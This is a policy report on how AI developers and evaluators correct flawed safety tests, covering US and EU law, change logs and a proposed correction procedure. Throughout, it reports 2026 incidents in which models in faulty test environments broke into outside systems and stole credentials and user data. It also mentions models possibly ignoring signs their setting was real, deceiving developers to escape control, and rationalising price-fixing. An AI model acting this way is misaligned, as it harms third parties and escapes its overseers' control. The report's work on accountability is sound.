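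| Who inspects the assessor | PCAOB | SEC or ESMA | The state that authorised it | No general inspector | No general inspector |
| Can the assessor withdraw its judgement without consent? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the journal's editor can | Depends on the contract |

The most serious difference is probably that AI evaluation lacks stable standards. Accounting principles change slowly, so two auditors can usually agree on whether a figure was wrong when the company published it. AI evaluators revise their tests frequently, and revisions like METR's in January 2026 mix repairs with new material. Under AS 2905, an auditor asks whether its report would have been different if it had known the new facts. An AI evaluator would often have to answer yes just because its methods had improved, so it needs a narrower criterion that separates errors from ordinary progress.

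An AI evaluation is also harder to repeat than an audit. Herbalife's new auditor could go back to the same books, but an AI evaluator may have lost access to the model. A correction can still matter even after a newer model has replaced the one evaluated, because the developer's later safety claims may build on the old result.

Licensing and inspection would help less with discovering errors than one might expect. Moody's found its coding error through a mismatch with a bank's model, and a newspaper made it public. Inspectors of medical products caught PIP, rather than the authorities that supervised TÜV. The assessor's regulator did not find the problem first in either case. A licence mainly gives a regulator the power to act afterwards, by demanding better controls or stopping an assessor from working. That power has gaps, since the SEC could not be sure it had jurisdiction over Moody's.

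Most of PIP's victims could also produce papers showing which implant they had received, and the 6,205 who could not were removed from the case. People harmed after relying on an AI safety claim may have no comparable proof. Someone who used a model because its system card described it as safe would have to connect the harm to a particular claim, and then to the faulty test behind it.

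## What does the law require when a published safety claim proves wrong?

No American statute in force in December 2026 expressly requires a developer to correct a system card after learning that an outside test was flawed. Several laws forbid misleading statements, and a developer that knowingly leaves a serious error in place may be breaking one of them. No court is known to have applied these laws to a system card. European Union law comes closest to requiring a correction, but its requirement mainly concerns a report to a regulator. None of these laws requires an evaluator to tell the public about its own mistake.

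### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the state's main law on advanced AI and took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which it calls frontier developers, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It doesn't cover models trained with less computing, even if they are capable.

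SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds listed in the law, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A false claim that a model can't carry out such an attack could therefore break the law, but a wrong score on an ordinary programming test would not.

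The ban doesn't apply if the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The ban covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones.

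Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and a system card can serve as that report. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to name the evaluators or describe their methods. The law doesn't expressly require them to revise the report later. It is stricter about the safety framework, in which a large developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. If the developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

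Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But nearly every kind of incident the law covers requires actual death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, which counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The models in Irregular's tests stole credentials and data but are not known to have injured anyone, so their developers probably had nothing to report under the law. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) also describes the bar for reporting as high.

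SB 53 places no duties on evaluators. It protects certain employees who report dangers, but the protection seems meant for a developer's own staff, so people who work for an evaluator may not be able to rely on it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* says the act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The act bans certain false or misleading statements, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and, like SB 53, it requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new model. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

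The shorter deadline would probably not have brought the 2026 break-ins to light sooner. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, state definitions of a critical incident generally require actual harm such as death, injury or loss of property. New York dropped a requirement for outside audits from the final Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A large developer's safety framework must still address outside evaluation, but the published summaries of the Act mention no duties for the evaluators.

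### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause harm on a large scale. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Under the Act as adopted, the European Commission could fine developers for breaches from 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

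The safety chapter of a code of practice published in July 2025 describes how developers can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused and has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

The Act doesn't generally ban misleading public statements about a model's safety, although the Commission can fine a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to its requests. A separate EU law against unfair commercial practices covers misleading claims to consumers.

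The code's rules on updates go further than any American law. Each signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a model report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined, for example because the risk assessment now appears materially inaccurate. A flawed outside test could undermine the justification in this way. The signatory must complete the update within a reasonable time, record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. But the public may never see the correction, because signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

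The code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

These rules could cover an incident during testing, because the code applies throughout a model's life, but it is unclear whether they covered the incidents in Irregular's tests. Stealing people's data may breach EU rules that protect fundamental rights, but nobody has said whether any victim was in the EU. Also, one of Anthropic's models was unreleased, and the Act mainly regulates models on the EU market.

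The AI Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them, as NPR reported. Signatories to the code, however, commit to using independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. Neither the Act nor the code makes evaluators responsible for correcting their results.

### Consumer and investor protection

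American consumer law is older and much broader than SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC, which enforces the act, considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. Good faith is generally no defence. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. In 2025, for example, the FTC accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text.

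The Act doesn't expressly require anyone to update a claim, and it sets no deadline for reporting a test incident. But a claim can keep misleading customers for as long as it stays on a company's website. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it usually obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates it.

An evaluator can break this law too. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, paid $200,000 in 2014 to settle FTC charges. It had told the public that it rechecked every certified site each year, but failed to do so more than 1,000 times. An AI evaluator that falsely claimed to have checked its network would be in a similar position, but one that checked honestly and missed something would be much harder to pursue. Nonprofits such as METR mostly fall outside the FTC's authority.

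Securities law matters more now that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. If a registration statement, the main document in such a filing, contains a material error when it takes effect, buyers of the shares can sue the company even if the error was innocent. An error is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Anthropic could therefore be liable for repeating a flawed test result in its registration statement, even if it reasonably trusted the evaluator.

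This is also the only regime under which an evaluator might be directly liable to investors. Experts who agree to be named as the source of part of a registration statement can be liable for that part, unless they had reasonable grounds to believe it after a reasonable investigation. Congress listed accountants, engineers and appraisers, along with anyone else whose profession gives authority to their statements. Whether that includes AI evaluators seems to be untested. An evaluator can avoid the question by refusing to be named.

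Outside the registration statement, SEC Rule 10b-5 forbids false statements and half-truths in connection with buying or selling shares. A company violates the rule only if it knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone is not a violation. Google's silence until September about its Gemini incidents would therefore be hard to challenge under this rule, unless that silence made something else Google said misleading.

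Some federal courts recognise a duty to correct. In *Stransky v. Cummins* (1995), an appeals court said that a company must correct a statement within a reasonable time if it believed the statement when it made it but later learns that it was false from the start. The Supreme Court has not settled whether this duty exists.

Listed companies must also report material cybersecurity incidents to investors within four business days of deciding they are material. That rule covers threats to a company's own systems and information, so it doesn't obviously apply when a company's model attacks someone else.

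### A flawed test and an unchanged system card

Suppose a developer publishes a system card on 1 March saying that its new model can't carry out a major cyberattack by itself. It bases this claim largely on an outside evaluator's hacking test, which it has good reason to trust. On 1 April the evaluator tells the developer that many of the tasks were broken and the score was far too low. The developer leaves the card as it is.

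| Regime | What it probably requires | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No express correction, but the developer must not repeat the claim | Whether leaving the card online counts as making the statement again |
| RAISE Act | Nothing until January 2027, then probably much the same as SB 53 | How the ban treats statements that developers published earlier |
| EU AI Act and code | An updated model report for the AI Office, if the developer signed the code | Whether the public summary must change too |
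| Consumer law | Correcting or removing the claim | Whether customers rely on system cards |
| Securities law | A correction within a reasonable time, in courts that recognise the duty | Whether the error matters to investors |

The developer did not violate SB 53 on 1 March, because it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable evidence. Whether it is in violation after 1 April depends on how a court reads the good-faith exception. The developer would argue that it made the statement once, in March. The Attorney General could answer that a company makes a claim every day it offers the card to readers, and that from April the developer was no longer acting in good faith. The developer's reading is closer to the wording, which covers a statement that "was made" in good faith. If the developer repeats the claim in a blog post or in the system card for its next model, that is a new statement,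 and the exception will probably not protect it.

SB 53 could also require a correction indirectly. A large developer must comply with its own safety framework and can be fined if it doesn't. If the developer promised in its framework to revise risk assessments when new evidence undermines them, leaving the card and the assessment behind it unchanged may break that promise. A developer that made no such promise doesn't face this risk, so the law gives companies some reason to keep their frameworks vague.

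The case under consumer law is simpler because it depends little on what the developer believed. The claim is false and the developer is still publishing it. The case is weakest on whether the claim affects anyone's choices. A bank that reads system cards before choosing a model may well care about the result, but most people who pay for a chatbot have probably never opened a system card.

Any delay after 1 April matters to investors because the developer knows about the flaw by then. If it says nothing and somebody buys its shares, a court that follows *Stransky* could ask why it waited. The investor would still have to show that the error was important. An underestimate of hacking ability might be important if the true score would have delayed the model's release.

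All these answers assume that the flaw changes the conclusion. If the test was one of five and the other four support the claim, the developer probably has no legal duty to say anything. The law is also hard to enforce when nobody knows whether the conclusion is wrong, as with Irregular's faulty environment. A regulator would have trouble proving that a statement was false without knowing which scores were affected.

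The evaluator in the example has told its client, which is probably all its duty requires, and its contract may stop it from telling anyone else. If it had kept quiet, the developer could perhaps sue it for breach of contract or negligence. Members of the public would find it much harder to sue. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that an auditor is generally liable for ordinary negligence only to its client. Other people can sue over a negligent false statement only if the auditor meant to influence them with it. A court that treated AI evaluators the same way would probably reject such claims from most readers of a system card.

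### When a test harms outsiders

The owners of the systems that models broke into have a separate complaint, whatever any system card claimed. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. A model can't be prosecuted, so a prosecutor would have to show that a person or company intended the access. The companies say that the developers believed the tests were closed and that Irregular meant them to be. That makes a prosecution for the first incidents unlikely, but a company that ran the same test again after learning of the fault would have a much weaker defence. British law similarly requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. UK AISI opened its internet connection on purpose, but says it did not intend its models to attack outsiders.

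The American Act also lets some victims sue, usually those who lost at least $5,000 within a year, but not for the negligent design of software. An owner would therefore do better to claim ordinary negligence under state law. Anthropic's admission that careful checks could have prevented the incidents would help such a claim. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, would also help, because it stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. But courts often refuse compensation for negligence if the victim lost only money. The owner might also have to sue both Irregular and the developer, each of which could blame the other.

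Data-protection law puts the first duty to report a breach on the organisation that was attacked. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation responsible for personal data must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the company whose user data Opus 4.7 downloaded falls under the GDPR, that duty fell on the company. Its 72 hours would have begun only when it learned of the breach. The organisations Anthropic reached seem to have learned of their breaches when Anthropic contacted them.

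Anthropic may also have duties. Its transcripts could contain copies of the stolen data, and the GDPR requires a company that stores and studies personal data to have a lawful reason to do so. Nobody has said whether any of the affected users were in Europe. California's data breach law is narrower than the GDPR. It covers an email address, for example, only together with a password or something else that gives access to the account.

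No prosecutor, data-protection regulator or consumer agency is publicly known to have acted over the incidents. Some may be acting in private, since Google said it had notified authorities but didn't name them. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and the state's first anonymised summary of them is not due until 2027. On 17 November, New York's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, but the unit can't enforce the RAISE Act before January.

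### California's plans for evaluators

California signed two laws about evaluators on 9 September 2026, but neither binds them yet. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), will from 2029 forbid anyone to conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. An executive order moved the registry's opening forward to 2027. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline.

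Registration is weaker than a licence, because an auditor supplies information about itself and doesn't have to pass a test. It also may not apply to the evaluators who matter most here, because a covered audit examines the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. Irregular's hacking tests and METR's time horizons measure what a model can do, so they probably don't count as covered audits unless a developer uses them to show compliance.

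An auditor that registers must state the limits of each audit, including gaps in its access, and keep the evidence for ten years. It must also update its own information in the public registry within 90 days, but it doesn't have to correct an audit report that turns out to be wrong. Keeping the evidence would still make later corrections easier, because someone could use it to establish which results came from a faulty setup.

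AB 1405 also forbids audits by anyone with a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. This could affect Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. NPR reported that Accenture also has an arrangement with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law, sees a possible conflict even in ordinary contracts between evaluators and the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). But her law allows reasonable payment for an audit.

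The second law, set out in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary higher tier called the independent verification organisation. The state must write procedures for suspending these organisations that take into account material misrepresentations in audit reports, failures to follow appropriate standards and lapses in cybersecurity. An evaluator could therefore lose its designation over a fault like Irregular's. But the law doesn't make anyone liable merely for failing to meet a standard.

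If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court may treat an audit that followed the state's standards as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have let courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Under that draft, an evaluator's mistake could have made it harder for victims to win compensation.

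On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for further AI safety measures. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that, under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and expand incident reporting. The September order had included a specific request for ways to cover loss-of-control incidents such as the recent hackings. The recommendations have no legal effect until legislators act on them.

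Illinois will require audits sooner. The state's law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits of developers' compliance, The Paypers reports. NPR said in the autumn that no law requires outside evaluation, but that will no longer be true once SB 315 takes effect, at least for audits of compliance.

### Federal proposals and the companies' pledge

Three federal bills would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills and mentions no liability for evaluators in any of them.

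| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Does it license evaluators? | Does it make them liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Enacted, compulsory from 2029 | Registration for compliance audits | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
| SB 813 | Enacted, voluntary | Optional state designation | Suspension, but no liability merely for missing a standard |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Yes in the July version | None reported |
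| MONITOR Act | Bill | Licenses models and relies on independent verifiers | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators test the models | None reported, but developers would be liable |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October | No | None reported |
| White House accord | Signed in September | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act would do most for outsiders like the owners of the systems in the 2026 case. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so an owner might not have to work out whether Irregular or Anthropic was careless. It would also put government evaluators inside the companies. If those evaluators made a mistake, victims might find it harder to sue the government than a private firm, because governments are often immune from such claims. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

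The FRONTIER Act resembles the supervision of accounting firms more closely. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the July version would let a new Commerce Department official license independent organisations to assess developers. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June draft that preceded the bill defined critical incidents without requiring actual harm. That definition might have covered break-ins during tests. It is unclear whether either provision survives in the revised bill, which still relies on independent verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards.

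In October, Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

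Of these measures, only the companies' own pledge has a December deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, promising internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. The board committees are to review compliance by the end of January.

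The accord is voluntary and doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It leaves open what an auditor should do about an error in its own work. A company that misses the December deadline will probably face no penalty. But if it tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its safeguards when none has, the FTC could treat that as an ordinary deceptive claim.

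## What should a correction say, who should hear it, and how soon?

The law mostly lets developers and evaluators decide what a correction contains and when it appears. Some print the old wording beside the new, while others change a published score without telling anyone. Researchers have proposed standards for reporting evaluations and flaws, but each covers only part of the problem.

### Change logs and unannounced edits

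Anthropic opens many of its system cards with a dated change log. The clearest entry is a single line in the card for Claude Opus 4.8. On 3 June 2026, Anthropic replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" and printed both phrases, so readers can see what changed.

Other entries are harder to use. The day after publishing the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its account of the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that had assessed the model's welfare, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. Anthropic didn't state in the log what the old findings were, what replaced them or whether its own conclusions changed. Readers have to compare two versions of a roughly 245-page document to find out.

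The logs also mix trivial changes with important ones. On 11 June, Anthropic listed a switch to American spelling alongside a new description of one of the safeguards in the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The new description was an update, not a correction, because Anthropic had changed the safeguard itself and the earlier description had been true when it appeared.

Sixteen days later, Anthropic corrected the alignment risk in the card's summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body. Until then, the summary, the part most people read, made the model look riskier than Anthropic thought it was.

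Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview contained an error that made the safety evidence look stronger than it was. Three days after publication, Anthropic explained that adversarial testing had covered only one key component of a monitoring system, and called this a clarification. But a successful test of one component supports a weaker claim than a test of the whole system, so Anthropic should have stated whether its conclusion still held. The original version remains online at a separate address, but the change log doesn't link to it.

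Outsiders can compare versions themselves using software that finds every difference, but someone still has to work out which differences matter. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) compares two July copies of that card and counts 251 modified sentences. Nearly all the changes were to formatting. The main addition was a change log with an entry about BrowseComp, a test of web research.

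A change log also doesn't help with an error that the developer hasn't noticed. In the Mythos Preview card, a chart about questions with false premises is captioned "Dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview has the tallest bar. Just below the chart, Anthropic writes that the model was the most likely to push back on false premises, so the chart almost certainly shows honesty and the caption reverses its meaning. A reader pointed this out publicly, along with a similar problem in a chart about hallucinations. The caption was still there in the version of 8 April. jc-aiwiki, a website of notes on AI, mentions further corrections on 14 April, but it is unclear whether they included the charts.

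OpenAI changed some published scores without logging the changes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published the post on 3 September, then took it down and republished it the same afternoon. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2% by the next evening. The score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on part of the FrontierMath benchmark went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. On OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, a hacking test, the score of the older GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 5.5% to 11.5%.

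OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few percentage points between runs and that its fixes gave the best estimate of "available model performance". That doesn't explain the ExploitBench change, because OpenAI itself said the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, and that it was considering a return to 5.5%. Not every change favoured OpenAI, since two Anthropic models gained on a medical test. The scores appeared in a launch post, so the changes don't show how OpenAI handles its system cards. But a hacking score that doubles can matter to a safety claim wherever it appears. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes, but wants companies to report what changed about the test whenever they revise a score.

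METR handles versions more carefully than either developer. When Anthropic revised its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR reviewed both the February and March versions. It published both reviews with an appendix on their differences and told readers to rely on the first, which covers the report as Anthropic originally sent it. METR did the same in May for the section on automated research, where it had found, among other faults, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. If METR had replaced its first review with the second, readers could have lost the record of mistakes that Anthropic had since fixed.

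In the May review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low, relying partly on evidence that arrived after the model's release, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. A developer that corrects a claim should likewise state both whether the conclusion is true on present evidence and whether the original evidence supported it, because the two questions are easily confused.

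### What the published proposals cover

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) come closest to describing a procedure for handling errors in an evaluation. They reviewed 68 papers on how developers report evaluations, then designed a short standard summary to accompany a model. Each summary would link to a form where anyone could challenge a claim. The developer would name the team that has to respond, and publish its criteria and timelines for deciding challenges. If the team confirmed a problem, the developer would correct the claim or run further evaluations.

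This proposal would have given the reader who spotted the honesty chart somewhere to send the complaint and a date by which to expect an answer. It works equally well for a wrong caption, a broken task or a weak inference, because the challenge concerns the claim, not the model. However, the developer judges challenges to its own claims. It also isn't specified what a correction must contain, or who should tell other developers that use the same test.

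In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise a proposal by 34 authors for dealing with flaws in AI systems, such as a model that gives dangerous mental health advice. A researcher would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the report would also include statistics on how often the flaw appears. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to every affected organisation. Currently, many researchers report a flaw to nobody, or to only one developer when several have the same problem.

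The proposal is not mainly about flaws in tests, such as an open network in a test environment, but its form could easily be adapted to identify the faulty environment and the dates of the fault. The coordination centre would be more useful. Irregular informed its own customers in late July 2026, but other evaluators could have made the same mistake, and no central body existed to warn them before the news broke.

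The third proposal, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), is a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological abilities. It covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, and its checklist has no item on correcting a published result. It would still make corrections easier, because developers would have to identify the exact model version, give the number of test items and state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. If a developer has stated that cutoff in advance, readers can check whether a corrected score changes the conclusion.

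OpenAI's changing hallucination rate shows why such details matter. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the Astra system card didn't give the number of items in that test. Rates of 4.2% and 2% would mean about four errors and two if the test had 100 items, a difference that chance could easily produce, but 420 and 200 if it had 10,000. In that case OpenAI would have to explain what it had changed.

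### A procedure for a faulty outside test

None of these proposals sets out the steps an evaluator and a developer should take when they discover that a test behind a published claim was faulty. The procedure below combines parts of the proposals with the rules of older professions and the experience of 2026. No organisation is known to have adopted it as a whole. The time limits are judgements based on what companies managed that summer.

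| Step | Who acts | Time from discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend reliance on the result | Evaluator and developer | Same day |
| Warn anyone harmed | Whoever holds the records | Within a day of identifying them |
| Tell every developer that uses the test | Evaluator | Two days |
| List the affected claims | Evaluator lists the runs, developer lists the claims | One week for a first list |
| Publish a first dated notice | Evaluator and developer | One week |
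| Rerun the test or bound the result | Evaluator, with access from the developer | About a month |
| Revisit the release decision | Developer | As soon as the list or the bound casts doubt on it |
| Publish the full correction and keep the old version | Evaluator and developer | When the other steps are complete |

**Suspending reliance** takes little effort and is easy to reverse. The developer adds a line beside the result in the system card saying it is under review, much as a journal editor issues an expression of concern. The line belongs in the card because someone who reads the card six months later is unlikely to search for old blog posts. If the fault could harm outsiders, the evaluator should also stop the tests, as Anthropic did on the day it found signs of internet use.

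People whose systems a model has attacked need a warning even before anyone knows the cause, because a stolen password is useful until its owner changes it. Anthropic took a weekend to start notifying the victims of its first three incidents. It may have needed that time to work out whom to contact, but an evaluator could save some of it by preparing contact procedures in advance. People who relied on a wrong safety claim are usually too many to contact individually, so they depend on the public notice.

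The evaluator must tell **other developers** about the fault, since only the evaluator knows who else used the test. Irregular told OpenAI two days after learning of the fault. The evaluator should warn even developers whose runs show no break-in, because the fault may have changed their scores. The warning should describe the fault precisely enough for each developer to check its own records.

**Listing the affected claims** takes both the evaluator, who knows which runs used the faulty setup, and the developer, who knows where it published the results. One result often appears in several places, as the Eleos findings did in the Mythos Preview card, and a developer may also compare a later model with the faulty score. The list also depends on good records. On 25 June, Anthropic admitted that the runs behind its published scores did not yet include a grading change it had described for one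 test. An evaluator can avoid such confusion by storing the environment and grader versions with every run.

**Rerunning the test** is the best way to replace a wrong score, but the evaluator may no longer have the model. It can then calculate how wrong the score could be. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hacking test has 200 tasks and the developer reported that its model solved 60 of them, or 30%. The evaluator later finds that 30 of the tasks had no working target, and the model failed all of those. If the other 170 results are sound, the model's true score on a repaired test lies between

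60/200 = 30% and (60 + 30)/200 = 45%.

If the developer's danger threshold is 50%, its claim that the model is below the threshold holds without a rerun, but if the threshold is 40%, the claim is in doubt. The best single estimate may still be about 35%, the model's success rate on the sound tasks, but the faulty tasks might have been easier than the rest. With a 40% threshold, the developer should not treat the model as safely below it until someone has rerun the 30 faulty tasks.

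The developer should review its release decision because it may have used the incorrect score to justify weaker safeguards, though it doesn't necessarily have to withdraw the model. For Opus 4.6, METR took some reassurance from weeks of public use without a major incident, and such evidence can partly replace a test that failed. It is weaker evidence about rare or deliberate misuse, which might not show up in a few weeks. If the developer keeps the model on sale, it should publish its reasons.

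**The final notice** should let readers understand the error without comparing documents. For the invented example, it might read:

> Correction, 12 May. On 1 March we reported that the model solved 30% of the tasks in this hacking test. Thirty of the 200 tasks had no working target. The true score is between 30% and 45%, so we withdraw our conclusion that the model is below our 40% threshold. The evaluator found the fault on 14 April and told all its customers on 16 April. We have restored the stronger safeguards while it repeats the tests. We will report the results by 12 June.

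The developer should also keep the original card online, with a link at the top to the notice. The corrected card should link back to the original. Readers can then see what the developer claimed when it released the model. Without the old version, they could not tell whether a later statement corrects an error or reports new evidence.

### Early or complete?

A company that discovers an error can publish an account quickly and risk getting some of it wrong, or wait until it understands the whole problem. Anthropic published its first account of the Irregular incidents on 30 July and a revised one on 9 September. Waiting for the revised account would have delayed Anthropic's first disclosure by 41 days.

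The early notice was useful. Anthropic urged other developers to search their own records, and described the open network in enough detail for them to know what to look for. OpenAI and Meta disclosed their incidents within the next six days, although Irregular's private warnings may have mattered more than Anthropic's example. But the early notice also gave readers an account of the models' motives that Anthropic withdrew six weeks later.

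Anthropic could have had most of the benefit without that drawback by publishing the facts and leaving the causes open. It knew in July that the network had been open, how many runs it had searched, and which systems the models had entered. It did not know what the models believed, but nobody needed to know this to change a password or check a network. In earlier system cards, Anthropic had also described biased reasoning and recklessness, the two faults it later blamed. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* mentions an earlier case in which Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing. Anthropic therefore had reason in July to consider that the models themselves might be at fault.

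The interim post of 31 August was a better template for an early notice. Anthropic called its findings preliminary and listed questions it had not yet answered, including whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real. It could have published much the same list in July.

Facts are sometimes hard to separate from causes. An engineer can confirm from the settings that "the network was open", even though that is partly an explanation. "The model believed it was in a simulation" is an inference from what the model wrote, even though it sounds like a fact. A reasonable rule for an early notice is to include what someone else could confirm from the records and label everything else as a hypothesis.

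Even factual claims can change, as Anthropic's count did with the fourth incident. A company can allow for this by stating what it searched and calling the number a count so far. Anthropic gave the size of its search and promised to update the notice if any details changed. A copy of the notice from 9 September, the day the new account appeared, still gives the old explanation with no pointer to the new one. Anthropic may have added a pointer later, but people who follow old links need one from the day a new account appears.

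An early notice also makes it easy to postpone the rest indefinitely. Meta promised a retrospective and Irregular promised a white paper, for example, but neither gave a date. A company that can't yet say when it will publish its conclusions can still set a date for its next progress report.

### Objections to fuller and faster corrections

A detailed notice could help attackers, and Longpre and Appel point out that publishing a flaw before anyone fixes it is riskier when other systems have the same flaw. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to repair a test environment before describing it. But Irregular's repair took less than a day, so security concerns can't justify weeks of silence about a fault like that.

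Some details are still dangerous to publish after the repair, such as the questions in a test about biological weapons. For original results, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The same arrangement would work for corrections. The independent body could confirm that the new score supports the conclusion without revealing the questions.

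Victims' privacy is a stronger reason for holding back evidence. Anthropic initially offered to publish only one transcript, the PyPI run, to protect the organisations whose systems its models had entered. When Anthropic assured the US congressman Greg Casar that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the incidents, he objected that no outsider could evaluate this "while you withhold the logs". Both positions are reasonable. A transcript can contain passwords, personal data and enough detail to identify a company, but people have little reason to trust an assurance that nobody can check. Letting METR read the full transcripts is a sensible compromise, provided METR can publish its conclusions. The public notice should give the date, the kind of data involved and the number of people or organisations affected, but it rarely needs to name a victim.

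Evaluators also have to keep each customer's secrets from its rivals. An evaluator can send all its customers the same description of a fault without saying who else received it. But if it has only two customers and publishes the total number of break-ins, each can subtract its own number and learn the other's. The evaluator could instead publish the dates and nature of the fault, and leave each developer to publish its own count. Customers should agree to this in their contracts, because negotiating it after something has gone wrong will be slow.

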